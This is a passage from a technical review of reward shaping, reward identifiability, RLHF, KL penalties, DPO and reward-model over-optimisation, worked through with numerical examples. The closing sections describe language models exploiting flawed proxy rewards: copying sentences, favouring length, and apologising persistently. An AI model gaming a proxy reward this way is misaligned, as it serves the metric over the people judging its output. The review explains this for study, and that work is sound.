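The first bracket adds γΦ(x₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to the potential of every later state, so after T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

If the task never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the added rewards sum to −Φ(x₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

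The Bellman equation gives the same result for each action. Klassen's slides subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q and rearrange the right-hand side, which turns it into the Bellman equation of the shaped task. The new Q-values are therefore

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The shift depends on the state but not on the action. It is the same for every policy, so policies that were nearly the best stay nearly the best. V(s) also falls by Φ(s), which leaves advantages unchanged.

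### The three-state chain with a potential

In the original chain from the first section, the last step gives a reward of 1, the exit at s1 gives 1.5 and γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, a designer might set the potential to 1 at s1, 2 at s2 and 3 at s3, and to 0 for both ways of ending the task.

| Action | Reward | Added term | New reward | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
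| Exit at s1 | 1.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| s2 to s3 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| s3 to goal | 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Both Q-values at s1 fall by 1, the potential of s1, so exiting is still 0.69 better than going on.

The agent gets a bonus for each of the first two steps and loses 3 points at the goal. A trainer who gave the same bonuses as praise would be unlikely to take those points away. Without that deduction, going on would be worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 = 2.24, and the agent would no longer exit.

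The potential has to be zero at the end of the task, which is easy to get wrong because it seems natural to give the goal the highest potential. If the goal had a potential of just 1 and the exit still had 0, going on would gain 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which is more than the gap of 0.69. Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned from data will not necessarily be zero at the end, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

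### How shaping can speed up learning

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the chain, the potentials are then 1.5, 0.9 and 1. The reward for going on from s1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.69, and the reward for every other action becomes 0. These new rewards are the actions' advantages, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly.

Nobody has this function in advance, since computing it means solving the task, but a rough estimate may help. In one of the original test tasks, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, receiving a reward of -1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. Ng and colleagues estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 and used the negative of this number as the potential. In a second task, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential depended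 on how many flags it had already collected.

People can supply this kind of knowledge without assigning a potential to every state, which they may find hard. Bahrpeyma describes a 2021 method by Okudo and Yamada in which people name only intermediate states on the way to the goal, and the method converts these into a potential.

A potential acts like a first guess at the Q-values. As Bahrpeyma explains, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a Q-learning agent with a table of values learns in the same way whether it receives the shaping term or starts with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Experience gradually corrects a bad potential, just as it corrects a bad first guess.

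However, the theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2023 study in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse in some settings. Another study found that adding a constant to the potential affected how well shaping worked for agents with neural networks, although in theory the constant does not change the best policy.

### Why no other addition is always safe

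Conversely, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities. The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows how other additions fail. Suppose an added term F has different discounted totals along two endless routes from the same state. Since the designer does not know the dynamics, the agent may be able to choose freely between these routes. The task's own reward may also be zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. In that case, adding F makes one route better than the other and changes the set of best policies.

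A safe F must therefore have the same discounted total along every route from a given state. If Φ(s) is minus that total, separating the first step from the rest gives −Φ(s) = F(s,s') − γΦ(s'), which rearranges to the potential-based formula F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The original proof assumed that any state might follow any other, but designers usually know more than this. In a grid, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are but still knows that an agent cannot jump to a distant square. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition in such cases, provided that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to them.

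For a single task whose dynamics and rewards are fully known, many other changes also leave the best behaviour unchanged. In the chain, any last-step bonus below about 0.85 does so, but that limit depends on the exit's reward of 1.5. If the exit's reward were 1, a bonus of 0.5 would be enough to make the agent go on.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the reward changes that leave the best behaviour unchanged in one known task. The designer can choose any new value function, as long as under the new rewards the best actions in each state achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. For example, the designer can add an arbitrarily large penalty to an action that was already a mistake. However, the designer has to know which actions are best to make full use of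 these options.

Some newer methods avoid the restriction by keeping track of bonuses. Bahrpeyma describes one from 2024, Generalized Reward Matching, for bonuses that encourage an agent to explore. It subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, and the amount it subtracts can depend on the episode's whole history. Praise handled this way could influence what the agent tries, but no policy could gain from it overall.

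### The dilemma for human feedback

Jenner and colleagues also proved that an addition is safe exactly when all policies would be equally good if the addition were the only reward. This severely limits human feedback. If a trainer wants the agent to go down the chain instead of exiting, the feedback has to raise the value of going on by more than 0.69 relative to exiting. No potential can do this, because it changes both values by the same amount. Potential-based feedback can help the agent find the best policy sooner, but it cannot express a new preference about what the agent should do, and feedback that does is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

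Whether this is a problem depends on why people are giving feedback. If the task reward is correct but the agent learns slowly, the trainer needs the potential-based form. If the reward is wrong or leaves something out, feedback in this form can't correct the mistake, because the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same.

Standard RLHF for language models usually has no task reward to protect. Adding a potential-based term to a reward of zero would leave every response equally good. Bahrpeyma therefore argues that one cannot ask whether the learned reward preserves the original task. The relevant question is the statistical one of whether the reward model stays accurate as the language model's behaviour changes.

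Shaping can still be useful after the reward model has scored a response. Chan and colleagues (2024) spread the final score over the tokens of the response, and Bahrpeyma classifies their method as equivalent to potential-based shaping. The method changes when the language model receives reward but not which responses are best.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that they claimed could use any advice without changing the best policies. It treats the advice as a reward, learns a value function for it, and uses that function as a potential that changes during training. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could change the best policies, and that correcting the mistake removed much of the method's benefit. Behboudian and colleagues' own method uses advice only to choose actions and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero, much like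 action biasing in Knox and Stone's experiments.

Bahrpeyma's review fits this pattern too, as none of its 21 entries for additive methods whose shaping changes during training takes those changes from a live trainer. The methods in the review that learn from trainers either replace the reward or directly affect the agent's choices and updates. The review is not a systematic survey, so this may partly reflect which papers it includes.

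### Rewards that fit the same comparisons

Changes that leave behaviour the same also make a reward harder to infer. If two rewards lead to the same judgements, no amount of feedback can show which one people have in mind. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable.

In the shaped chain, for example, suppose people compare whole episodes according to the Bradley-Terry model. With either reward, the return from exiting is 0.69 higher than the return from going on, so people choose the exit about 67% of the time, and these comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards.

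Shorter segments would reveal the difference. With the original reward, the last step has a reward of 1 and the first has 0, so people would prefer the last step about 73% of the time. With the shaped reward, the last step has −2 and the first has 0.8, so people would prefer the first step about 94% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues proved what cannot be learned about a reward even from unlimited data. Their results assume that people's choices depend on the discounted return and, if the choices are noisy, that the amount of noise is known.

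| What people compare | What the data cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise | The rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole episodes, with Bradley-Terry noise | The rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping by any potential that is equal at all starting states |
| Whole episodes, always choosing the higher return | At least the above, and the scale of the reward |
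| Lotteries over whole episodes | Exactly the above: unreachable steps, such shaping, and scale |

The potential has to be equal at all starting states because shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its starting state. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing episodes from both would reveal the difference. Unreachable steps are those the agent can't reach from any starting state, so they never appear in an episode that people judge.

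Noisy choices can contain more information about rewards than perfect ones. A person who always picks the better episode reveals only the order, but in the Bradley-Terry model, how often they pick it also reveals the size of the difference. Working out that size requires knowing the noise level, since doubling all rewards and making people's choices twice as noisy would produce the same frequencies. It also requires people's mistakes to follow the model closely, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes.

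### When the ambiguity is harmless

If every reward that fits the data has the same best policies, a program that only needs a good policy can use any of them without identifying the true one. Scaling the reward, shaping it or changing the rewards of unreachable steps does not change the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most kinds of data is harmless for finding a good policy.

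Comparisons without noise are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because two rewards can produce the same comparisons but favour different actions. Suppose a task takes one step and has three outcomes, which are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the person. The rewards 0, 2 and 3 would produce the same comparisons. Now suppose one action always leads to the middle outcome, while another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. This gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome if the middle outcome is worth 1, and worse if it is worth 2. The learned reward may therefore favour the wrong action. Asking people to compare gambles as well as single outcomes would show which action they prefer.

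### When the ambiguity is dangerous

The ambiguity becomes a problem when a program learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, for example when a robot moves from a simulation to the real world. Suppose there is a locked door at s2 in the chain. Nobody sees the agent go through it, so the comparisons don't constrain the reward for that step, and the reward model might set it to 5. While the door is locked, that value has no effect. Once someone unlocks it, going to s2 and through the door is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from s1, so the agent stops exiting.

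Rewards inferred from demonstrations can also be wrong in a new environment where the same action leads to different outcomes. Suppose an action ends on dry ground or on ice with equal probability. A reward of 2 for dry ground and 0 for ice has the same average as a reward of 0 for dry ground and 2 for ice, so both lead to the same Q-values and the same behaviour, and demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the action ends on dry ground 90% of the time in a new environment, it is worth 1.8 with the first reward and 0.2 with the second.

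Skalse and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. If the data depend only on Q-values, the learned reward can give any average reward to every action whose transition probabilities have changed, even slightly. Comparisons of episodes are less vulnerable, because people can see where each step ended and can say they prefer dry ground.

Shaping preserves the best behaviour even when the dynamics change, because the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers all transition probabilities. But the theorem assumes that γ stays the same. Two rewards that are interchangeable at one discount factor can lead to opposite choices at another. When γ in the chain drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the shaped reward makes going on worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.65 and exiting worth 0.5, so going on is better. With the original reward, exiting is better because it is worth 1.5 and going on is worth 0.25.

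Combining two kinds of feedback reduces the ambiguity only if each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds fail to rule out similar sets of rewards within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

All these results assume that people's judgements or actions follow the model that the program uses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses what happens to rewards inferred from behaviour that doesn't follow the model. For example, most methods assume that people discount future rewards by a constant factor, but research in psychology suggests that people discount hyperbolically. When the model is wrong in this way, more data may lead the program to a wrong reward instead of leaving several possible ones.

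### When the added signal changes during training

The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed Φ, but feedback and estimates change as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. In their version, the added term is

γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

where t counts the agent's steps. The potential of the state it leaves is the one that applies at departure, and the potential of the state it enters is the one that applies on arrival. The arrival term of each step then still cancels the departure term of the next.

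A common mistake is to multiply the whole shaping term by a weight that shrinks. Suppose a designer uses the potentials 1, 2 and 3 in the chain and gives the shaping a weight of 1 on the first step, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. Realistic schedules shrink more slowly, but this one makes the effect easy to see. The added terms become 0.8, 0.35 and −0.75, with a discounted sum of about +0.51, because the early bonuses get more weight than the final penalty that would otherwise offset them. Going on is now worth 1.32, compared with 0.5 for the exit.

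The correct version applies the weights to the potentials themselves. The first term is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = −0.1, the second is −0.325 and the third is −0.75. Their discounted sum is −1, the same as with fixed potentials, and the agent exits.

If the weight changes only between episodes, the terms within each episode still cancel. But the agent's value estimates may be out of date, because they combine rewards from episodes with different weights. The theorem identifies the best policy but does not show that a particular algorithm will find it while the rewards keep changing.

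Bahrpeyma adds a restriction that matters when people supply the potential. If the potential depends only on time, the guarantee applies to the original task with a clock added to its state. If it depends on what the agent has learned or on what has happened so far, the guarantee applies only to a larger problem whose states include that information, so it does not show that the best policy of the original task is unchanged. This second case includes a trainer who revises the potential after watching the agent.

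### Stored experience and rescaled rewards

Many agents learn repeatedly from past steps stored in a replay buffer. If the potential changes, the shaping terms of those steps become out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recalculating them.

Suppose the buffer contains a trip down the chain, and a trainer then raises the potential of s3 from 3 to 4. If the program uses the new potential for the state each step enters but the old one for the state it leaves, entering s3 adds 0.9 × 4, while leaving it still subtracts only 3. This raises the value of going on from s1 by 0.81, from −0.19 to 0.62. Exiting is worth 0.5, so the agent now goes on instead of exiting.

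If the program instead recalculates both potentials for every stored step, the terms cancel again and the agent exits. The rewards then match those of ordinary fixed shaping. But each further revision creates a new shaped task with different Q-values, and there is no general proof of how well an agent learns as these revisions continue.

This affects a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that learns a potential from preferences. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, compares pieces of behaviour. The program trains the potential on these comparisons, retrains it periodically and recalculates the stored rewards. The design is promising because a potential can use a lot of information about progress without changing the task. However, Bahrpeyma could not confirm the claimed guarantee because the published description is unclear about how the program recalculates the rewards.

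Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards to a convenient range, can also interfere with the cancellation. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But programs often divide by a running estimate of the rewards' size, and if this estimate changes during an episode, it acts like the shrinking weight above. If the program also subtracts the average reward, the reward at every step shifts by a constant, which can change whether the agent gets more reward by ending the task or continuing.

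Clipping, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, can change the best behaviour even when nothing changes over time. In the shaped chain, the last step has a reward of −2. If the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1, that penalty is one point too small. Going on is then worth 0.8 + 0.63 − 0.81 = 0.62, so the agent goes on instead of taking the exit, which is worth 0.5. Clipping the original task reward before adding the shaping term would avoid this error, but it would also cut the exit's reward from 1.5 to 1.

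## Inferring a reward from comparisons

Many tasks have no existing reward to add human feedback to. A program can infer the whole reward for them by training a reward model on people's comparisons. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced this kind of learning in 2011. It later became the usual way to put human judgement into the reward of a language model.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

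*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human feedback to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. That is too much behaviour for people to judge, so they judged less than 1% of it, and a reward model trained on their judgements scored the rest.

They asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their labellers found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale, and in tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

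Comparisons can also be easier for a reward model to learn from. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward. The program reported either which of two clips had more reward or the exact total for a clip. In simulated robotics, comparisons worked much better, although totals contain more information. The researchers thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made totals hard to predict. In Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

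### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two pieces of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by summing the rewards of its steps, without discounting. This assumes that people do not care when in the clip something good happens. It also assumes that people judge the rewards in the clip. Under a rival account, the regret model, they instead judge how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones.

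Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = log [P / (1 − P)]

where log is the natural logarithm. The gap in scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds.

| People who prefer A | Odds | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The reward gap mixes how much better one answer is with how consistently people prefer it. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, and 99% of people prefer the one without it. The gap is 4.60. If one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, but many readers miss the error and only 75% prefer the safe answer, the gap is 1.10. The reward model then penalizes the spelling mistake about four times as much as the dangerous dose.

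The gap also depends on what the designer assumes about mistakes. In the plain formula, the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, 75% agreement gives a gap of 1.25 and 90% gives 2.83, while 99% is impossible because agreement cannot exceed 95%.

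To train the reward model, the program adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function from the formula above. Suppose three out of four people prefer A. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives A and B the same score, 0.56 if the gap is 1.10, and 0.65 if the gap is 2.20. The best gap is 1.10, which matches the 75% in the table. If everyone prefers A, however, a larger gap always gives a smaller loss, so no finite gap is best. The gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for extreme scores.

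The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot show whether an ordinary step is worth −1, 0 or +1. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. That choice would matter in a task the agent can end early, but they had removed early endings because an ending can itself reveal what the task is.

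### Learning a backflip from short clips

In the 2017 experiments, three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the reward model's current scores. A person compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal or said that they were not comparable. The reward model kept learning from all the comparisons collected so far. It consisted of several models, and the program selected the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although in some tasks random selection worked better.

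A typical comparison took a person three to five seconds. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. The results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro the agent did better than one trained with the same type of algorithm on the game's own score. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, which helped an agent that would rarely have passed one by chance.

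The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward function. With 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright.

Collecting human feedback throughout training mattered. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. The early clips showed an unskilled agent, so the reward model learned only part of what makes good play.

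### From clips to text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Their labellers chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two, because most of the effort goes into reading the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model extends easily to four texts, with the probability of choosing one equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r for all four. After training on 5,000 choices, the model produced descriptive writing that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

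Summaries were less successful. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers seem to have used it as a quick sign of accuracy, and the reward model learned this shortcut along with their judgement.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their labellers more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

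They also tested what the reward model had learned. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model gave the correct version a higher score 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

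*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. When the developers shuffled all comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in up to eight comparisons. Processing all comparisons for a prompt together prevented the overfitting. The reward model predicted its labellers' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

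### How the score enters the reward

A language model that only maximises the reward model's score may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore adds the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts, the reward for token a in state s is

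r(s,a) = −β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], plus the reward model's score if a is the last token

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, uses 0.05 in most experiments and 0.0325 with larger reward models.

Suppose a response has three tokens and a score of 1.2, and β is 0.1.

| Token | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
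|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.11 | 1.2 | 1.09 |

The rewards add up to 1.09. The whole response is now three times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the penalty term subtracts 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11. The term can add a small bonus at a single token, as it does at the second one, but its average over the model's own responses is never positive.

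The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the model from giving the same answer every time. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to define part of the task. Their labellers judged only style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

### The soft Bellman equation

Unlike an ordinary reward, the KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. The same token in the same state receives a larger penalty as the model becomes more likely to choose it. The best policy therefore no longer always picks the action with the highest Q, so the maximum in the Bellman equation has to change.

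Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, write the new equation as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γβ log Σ π_ref(a'|s') e^(Q(s',a')/β)

Here r(s,a) is the reward without the penalty, so it is the reward model's score for the last token and 0 for all others. The sum runs over all possible next tokens a'. There is no sum over next states because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The second term disappears after the last token, and γ is usually 1.

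The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum. Suppose the reference model gives two next tokens a probability of one half each, and their Q-values are 1.10 and 0. The ordinary maximum is 1.10 and the average is 0.55. The soft maximum is 1.03 with β = 0.1, 0.69 with β = 1 and 0.56 with β = 10. As the penalty gets stronger, the soft maximum falls from near the ordinary maximum towards the average under the reference model.

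With β = 1, always choosing the better token would cost a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 and leave only 0.41. The model does better if it keeps some probability on the other token. The best policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ π_ref(b|s) e^(Q(s,b)/β)

where the sum runs over all tokens b. In the example it chooses the better token 75% of the time.

### Why the size of the gap matters

The same formula applies to whole responses, with the reward model's score in place of Q. The odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and 75% of people prefer the first, so the gap is log 3. With β = 1, the best policy favours the first response by 3 to 1, the same odds as among the people. With β = 0.1, the odds are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1,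 and with β = 0.05 they are about 3.5 billion to 1.

The two responses are ranked the same way in all three cases, but the first policy gives the less popular answer a quarter of the time and the others almost never do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but with a KL penalty, the multiplication has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Anything that makes people's choices more consistent, including an easily noticed spelling mistake, therefore moves the model further from the reference model.

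The best policy also depends on the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the better response once for every 999 times it gives the other, the best policy with β = 1 still gives the better response about 0.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the better response about 59 times as often as the other.

Most developers use algorithms that adjust the policy directly, but ShiQ, a method by Clavier and colleagues, trains with the soft Bellman equation. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. ShiQ trains the logits to behave like Q-values. This raises two problems familiar from simpler tasks. First, the original logits do not satisfy the equation even if every reward is zero, so training would change a model that needs no change. ShiQ corrects this with potential-based shaping. Second, each update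 would pass the final score back by only one token, as in the three-state chain, so ShiQ uses a version of the equation that covers many steps at once.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy. For a prompt x and a response y, that formula is

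π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss:

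loss = −log σ( β log [π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x)] − β log [π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x)] )

The policy now replaces the reward model. The implied reward of a response is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become. In the example with two equally likely responses and β = 1, a policy that gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% implies a gap of log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3, which fits 75% agreement exactly. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds have to reach 59,049 to 1 to imply the same gap.

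DPO training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. An implied reward gap of 2.20 gives a weight of 0.1 if it favours the winner and 0.9 if it favours the loser. Without these weights, the language model could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and did at least as well in summarisation and dialogue.

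DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and the need to generate new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a reference model and a choice of β. If each pair has only one label, the loss also keeps falling as the implied reward gap between the two responses grows, just as it does for a reward model when everyone agrees. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new kinds of response that the model starts to produce.

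The derivation treats a whole response as one action, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it also works token by token. For the best policy,

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

where V is the soft maximum of the Q-values. The right-hand side is the original reward with potential-based shaping, and the potential is the value function. DPO thus learns a reward for each token even though people judged only whole responses. These rewards are advantages, but many other token rewards would fit the same comparisons, so they do not reveal which words people had in mind.

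### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is a proxy reward, and training searches for responses that it scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less while the reward model's scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

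Measuring the effect in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised a language model's responses against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

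If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 and falls back to zero at 25. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more.

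Random error in the proxy score explains part of the effect. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error that varies as much as the gold score does. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has a gold score only 2 points above average, on average, because the other 2 points come from the error. But under this model, the average gold score would still rise with the proxy score. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires larger or more systematic errors among unusual responses.

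In their experiments, models trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores at any given divergence than models trained without it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred responses from DPO-type models to human ones. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in this rate and may have made it worse.

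### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The theory treats training as choosing the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of n responses has a reward about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A divergence of K is enough to choose the best of roughly e^K responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the others, so the gain is determined by whichever of these two limits is lower.

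The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so for that proxy the data show only that the peak gain grows very slowly. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

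If the formula is right, more comparisons help little. The 500-fold increase in the experiment raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that the divergence allowed during training should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies increasing it by only about 0.69. The experiments used labels from a reward model instead of people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, so the formula still needs to be tested under normal RLHF conditions.

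### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people for new comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues did this while their language model was learning to summarise Reddit posts, and retrained the reward model 19 times. People preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons collected at the start. Collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive, so a lot of recent work tries to learn more from existing ones.

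*PIRA* (2025) divides this work into methods that restrict the language model and methods that make the reward model more reliable. Restricting the language model limits the damage but often keeps the model from improving as much as it could. Developers can make the scores more reliable by combining several reward models or accounting for their uncertainty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also recommends estimating uncertainty, often with several models. If the models' scores for a response differ widely, the response is probably unlike the training data. Comparing scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same labellers.

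Other researchers update the reward model as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to training the reward model only on the original model's responses. Because the language model's responses change during training, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the kind of response the language model currently gives. It needs no new labels, and it continued to improve where standard training stagnated.

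*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model apologised persistently, and training collapsed. The paper's remedy is to give the reward model access to the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers used to compute the next token. These differed in over-optimised responses and changed during training even for the same text, so a reward model that sees them can adapt along with the language model.

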